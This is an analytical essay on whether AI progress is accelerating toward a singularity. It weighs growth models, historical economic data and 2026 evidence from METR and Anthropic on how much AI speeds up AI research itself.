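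The best reply to Chollet is Kurzweil's point that success attracts more resources, so progress increases the effort that produces further progress. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would have been very unlikely if its earlier models had been useless. AI systems that do research would add to this effort. Correcting for effort is right if we want to know whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it leaves out part of what drives progress if we want to know how fast machines will improve.

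Chollet partly allows for this, saying that resources could grow fast enough to bring faster than linear progress. But Anthropic's spending in that quarter comes to about $40 billion a year, and if it kept growing fourfold annually, it would pass $40 trillion after five years, more than the United States economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending must slow long before then, and progress will slow with it unless research productivity falls less quickly or effort comes from a cheaper source.

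### Reporting output and input together

A claim about the speed of progress is easier to judge if it comes with the growth of effort over the same years. A useful report would take these steps:

1. Name the measure of output and its scale, and give its growth rate with a margin of error.
2. List researchers, spending and computing separately. For computing, say whether the figure means yearly sales, the total stock or what the leading developers use.
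3. Compare output with the inputs of one and two years earlier as well, since effort takes time to produce results.
4. Divide the growth rate of output by the level of each input, using both a narrow and a broad count.
5. Give the gain from algorithms as a range, and state the amount of computation at which it applies.
6. Estimate how much of the extra effort earlier progress paid for, for example through sales.

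The available figures fill in only part of such a report for AI:

| Record | Output growth | Input growth | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | Steady at 35% a year | Researchers up 18-fold (8 to 26 on other counts) | Down 18-fold (8 to 26) |
| United States economy, 1930s to 2000s | Down by almost half | Researchers up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Leading AI models, 2024–2025 | Up from 0.35 to 0.69 index units a year | OpenAI's computing up about 16-fold; researchers unknown | Down about 8-fold per unit of computing; unknown per researcher |

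The AI figures compare the whole field's output with one company's computing, so the 8-fold fall is a very rough estimate. The most useful addition would be a count of AI researchers, weighted by pay as in the study of chips. Without it, nobody can say whether the faster progress since 2024 came from better research or more research.

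## Arguing from past growth to a singularity

People who expect a singularity think machines will soon do most AI research. The usual argument from past growth combines four claims, and past data can test some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Can past data test it? |
|---|---|
| The rate of progress has risen | Yes, on a stated measure and scale |
| It rose because progress speeds further progress | Partly, since growing budgets can produce the same curve |
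| Computing power or test scores track intelligence | Only for abilities that machines already have |
| Feedback will outrun diminishing returns once machines do the research | Only with data from after machines start doing it |

Growth in computing jumped in the 1940s but has slowed since 2005, so the long record gives mixed support to the claim that the rate of progress has risen. Even Kurzweil's rising curve came from a model in which people keep adding resources. But a singularity could follow a period of steady growth if machines took over research and growth then sped up for the first time. It could not happen if diminishing returns cancelled this feedback from machine research, so the claim about feedback matters most.

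### When feedback becomes explosive

A quantity A grows exponentially for ever if dA/dt = kA. Suppose instead that a higher A also raises the percentage rate:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

This is Ord's growth formula with r at 1 + e, where e is above zero and sets the strength of the extra feedback. Integrating from a starting value A0 gives

1/A^e = 1/A0^e − ekt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily. When it reaches zero, A is infinite, which happens at

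t = 1/(e k A0^e)

With k = 0.1, e = 0.5 and A0 = 1, the date is 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years away. A takes 10 years to reach 4, then reaches 16 in year 15 and 100 in year 18. The date depends heavily on e:

| e | A after 20 years | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.2 | Never |
| 0 | 7.4 | Never |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 20 |
| 1 | – | 10 |

After 20 years, the curves for −0.1, 0 and 0.1 differ by less than the uncertainty in Nordhaus's estimates for a single early machine. Yet on one curve growth slows forever, while on another it reaches infinity within a century. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such models "notorious" for this sensitivity and describes forecasts of explosive economic growth as a trivial consequence of it.

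Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the date it gives. A small positive e therefore shows that growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it, but it doesn't prove that a singularity is coming.

### Good and Vinge

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the argument about self-improving machines. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology's "ever accelerating progress", which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before (quoted in Nordhaus 2015, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*).

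Good's 1965 argument does not depend on past growth. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

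Good didn't say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last. If each takes a year, growth is exponential at 10% a year. If the first takes a year and each machine also works 10% faster than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 11 years. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good's premises allow all three outcomes, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

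In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to bring a jump in speed like the one from natural selection to human thought. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. The analogy is a good reason to think that a new kind of problem-solver can change the pace of progress, but it gives little indication of how fast machines would then improve themselves.

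### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, while the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before.

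They describe this as 600 times as fast as human growth, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Comparing logarithmic rates is fairer for growth this fast and gives a ratio of about 82, which is still very large.

In this invented example, AI starts as a negligible part of all research effort and grows 25-fold a year:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0.04 | 96 | 4% |
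| 2 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 5% |
| 3 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 28% |
| 4 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 468% |

Someone who extrapolated total effort from the first two years would have had almost no warning of the fourth.

More effort brings less than proportionately more progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard equation from economics:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so 100 times the effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. β is 2.4 because ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of the level of technology cuts the progress from a given effort by a factor of about five.

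On these figures, a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI research effort rises only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. That is still ten-million-fold in a decade, and by their calculation it brings more than 300 years of progress. (Solving the equation with effort rising continuously from today's level gives about 280.)

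The conclusion depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which experiments that must happen one after another limit what extra researchers can add. The rate of progress then depends on the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort makes progress only 13 times as fast. If effort climbs steadily to that level over the decade, progress averages about seven times as fast, or 70 years of progress in ten, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this version the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

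MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether AI could keep improving its own software without more hardware. Many inventions help their own developers a little without causing explosive progress. For instance, the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 probably saved time for the people designing the next photocopier. Sustained acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the quality of the software, many times in a row. Based on estimates of past software progress, they put the chance of this at roughly even.

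### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In 2012 the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a slowdown hypothesis. They accepted that machines might one day match human intelligence, but thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI was evidence against a singularity.

In a reply published with their chapter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that diminishing returns don't fit the history of evolution. Getting from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, took far longer than getting from *Australopithecus* to modern people. In his view, steady selection had therefore produced growing results, and a slowdown just above human level would require that trend to change sharply at that point. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average. The number of neutrons doubles about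 every 1,160 generations unless something absorbs them.

The evolutionary record is a fair objection to the claim that returns to intelligence must always fall. It is weak evidence about engineering, though, because we chose the lineage knowing where it ended. Yudkowsky also described the history of technology as roughly constant inputs producing growing outputs, but research inputs have risen enormously. His nuclear example can also support the opposite conclusion, because the reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.9994 new neutrons instead of 1.0006.

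Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He says extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad also cites the slowdown in world population growth.

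Thorstad is right that such a model needs strong support. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* answers the general point by noting that economic growth has already sped up greatly over history. Even someone who distrusts every detailed model should therefore give some probability to another acceleration. This reply supports a tenfold acceleration much better than it supports Bostrom's eighteen months.

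Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

That is true, but falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall for computer chips, which came as the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3-million-fold. If that increase in transistors had been able to supply 18 times as much research, chips would have kept improving at the same rate without more researchers. If it had supplied more than that, growth would have sped up even as research productivity fell.

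Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process goes at most ten times as fast.

| Share of the work that machines can speed up | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials lag, and that abundant machine researchers would design much better experiments. Slow experiments would still limit the fields that need them. But Thorstad's own example allows progress to become ten times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into a decade, so bottlenecks are a much stronger argument against infinite growth than against a very large acceleration.

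He also points to physical limits, such as the size of transistors, which are only about ten atoms wide. These limits are real but may be distant. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for each calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do.

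Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He invites believers in a singularity to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is one, though only for certain kinds of task. But it doesn't provide a way to convert hours of software work into the ability to design better AI, and an intelligence explosion depends on how the two are related.

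Thorstad raises a related objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers supported this by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who does not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

### Growth as a series of jumps

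Economic history offers another way to test whether growth accelerates continuously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output since two million BC. He fitted three periods of steady exponential growth, with an adjustable transition between each and the next:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
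| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's fit had an average error of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Some of that difference was inevitable, since the hyperbola has fewer adjustable numbers, but Hanson's reading describes the past at least as well as continuous acceleration does. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also treats the question as open.

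On Hanson's account, each new mode grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another jump of that size occurred, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. (In another version, Hanson wrote of days instead of weeks.) Estimates of when it might begin are much less precise. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as the earlier modes did, the jump should have begun in 1976 or 1996, both long past. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120.

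Hanson checked the method by using only data up to 1900 to forecast the following century. The three-mode model predicted that output would grow 22-fold, and an alternative model with four modes predicted 35-fold. Output grew 37-fold. His preferred model fits more recent history less well. It implies that growth should be heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but world output has grown by only 3% or 3.5% a year this century, a rate at which it takes 20 years or more to double.

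Two jumps are a very small sample from which to predict a third. But in Hanson's history, growth within each mode was steady, and the next mode began as a small, fast-growing part of the economy. For example, scientific journals were doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors slow down as they get larger, and only a few have raised the whole economy's growth rate to their own. The rapid growth of AI computing is therefore a possible sign of a new mode, but far from proof of one.

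### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was already raising economic growth. He argued that fast growth in computing matters only if information can easily replace other goods and inputs. People still need food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. If information is a poor substitute for these, the slow-growing parts of the economy eventually limit overall growth, however cheap computing becomes.

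Nordhaus checked United States data for seven things that should happen if information replaces conventional inputs well. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

| Expected sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast-growing productivity | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year since 1949, no faster after 1990 | Negative |
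| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a faster rate | Relative to wages, prices fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio fell slightly | Negative |
| Information takes a larger share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
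| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Five of the seven results were negative. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four out of six because it leaves out the spending test. Nordhaus then extended the positive trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get that high.

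These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2014, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus extended straight lines to forecast a process that is supposed to speed up. The signs he looked for would also appear only after machines had replaced a good deal of labour across the economy, while an acceleration in AI research could start inside a few companies. The data end before the arrival of the language models that now do some of that research.

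### What a steady past leaves open

The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use shows why a record of human research can't settle the matter. While people do the research, effort grows as fast as they train and hire researchers, and technology settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. If machines do the research and their effort rises in proportion to A, we can replace S with A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = αA^(1+λ−β). This is the feedback equation with e = λ − β.

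Here are two invented fields with the same history of growth:

| | Field X | Field Y |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| β | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Growth in human researchers | 8% a year | 12% a year |
| Progress with human researchers | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| e once machines do the research | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| What happens next | Infinite after 67 years | Growth slows for ever |

Past progress in both fields would follow the same straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no acceleration, yet one field explodes after the change and the other slows down. Past acceleration would be equally inconclusive, because employers could have caused it by hiring researchers at an increasing rate.

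Past data are still useful if they include research effort. We can tell that Field Y has steeper diminishing returns because it needed more new researchers to make the same progress. Even with a good count of AI researchers, we would have to assume that λ and β stay the same when machines replace people, that machines' research ability rises in proportion to their measured capability, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold them back.

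A long record of human progress therefore can't prove or rule out that machines will cause a change of regime. Failed predictions, including the false alarm of 1847, can't rule it out either. Better evidence has to come from research in which machines already do much of the work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most widely quoted figures don't measure the pace of progress. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 80% of the company's production code. Suppose that engineers used to write 100 lines a day. Claude's share would be 80% if they now wrote 20 lines and Claude wrote 80, which would leave total output unchanged, but also if they still wrote 100 and Claude added 400, which would make it five times as large.

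Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more useful measure, the volume of code. The company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree.

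People's estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) has since asked workers about speed and value separately, because AI can speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

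Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models speed developers up, but METR could no longer measure the effect properly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore lost tasks on which AI would have helped most, so its results probably understate the gain.

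The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which measured how fast the models themselves were improving. METR spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on computing, staff numbers and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

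Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times as fast on the lower estimate of 1.4.

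In August 2026, Anthropic told the public in its Risk Report that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

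Opinion was more cautious in the spring, when Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. METR's autumn findings are stronger evidence because METR had access to Anthropic's own data, although readers can't check the parts the company removed.

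Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
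2. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective work must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She puts it at perhaps 10 times by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to confirm her estimate, though self-reports have been wrong before. Her result also depends on how much of the progress in algorithms comes from researchers' work. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the second step would give 3 to 5 times.

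Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But one doubling of the rate doesn't show that the acceleration is compounding. In the feedback equation, a higher k would speed up growth once and leave it exponential, while a positive e would make the rate rise again with every improvement in the models. A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which of these happened. If the rate rose again over the next year while computing grew no faster, a one-time gain would be a much less likely explanation.
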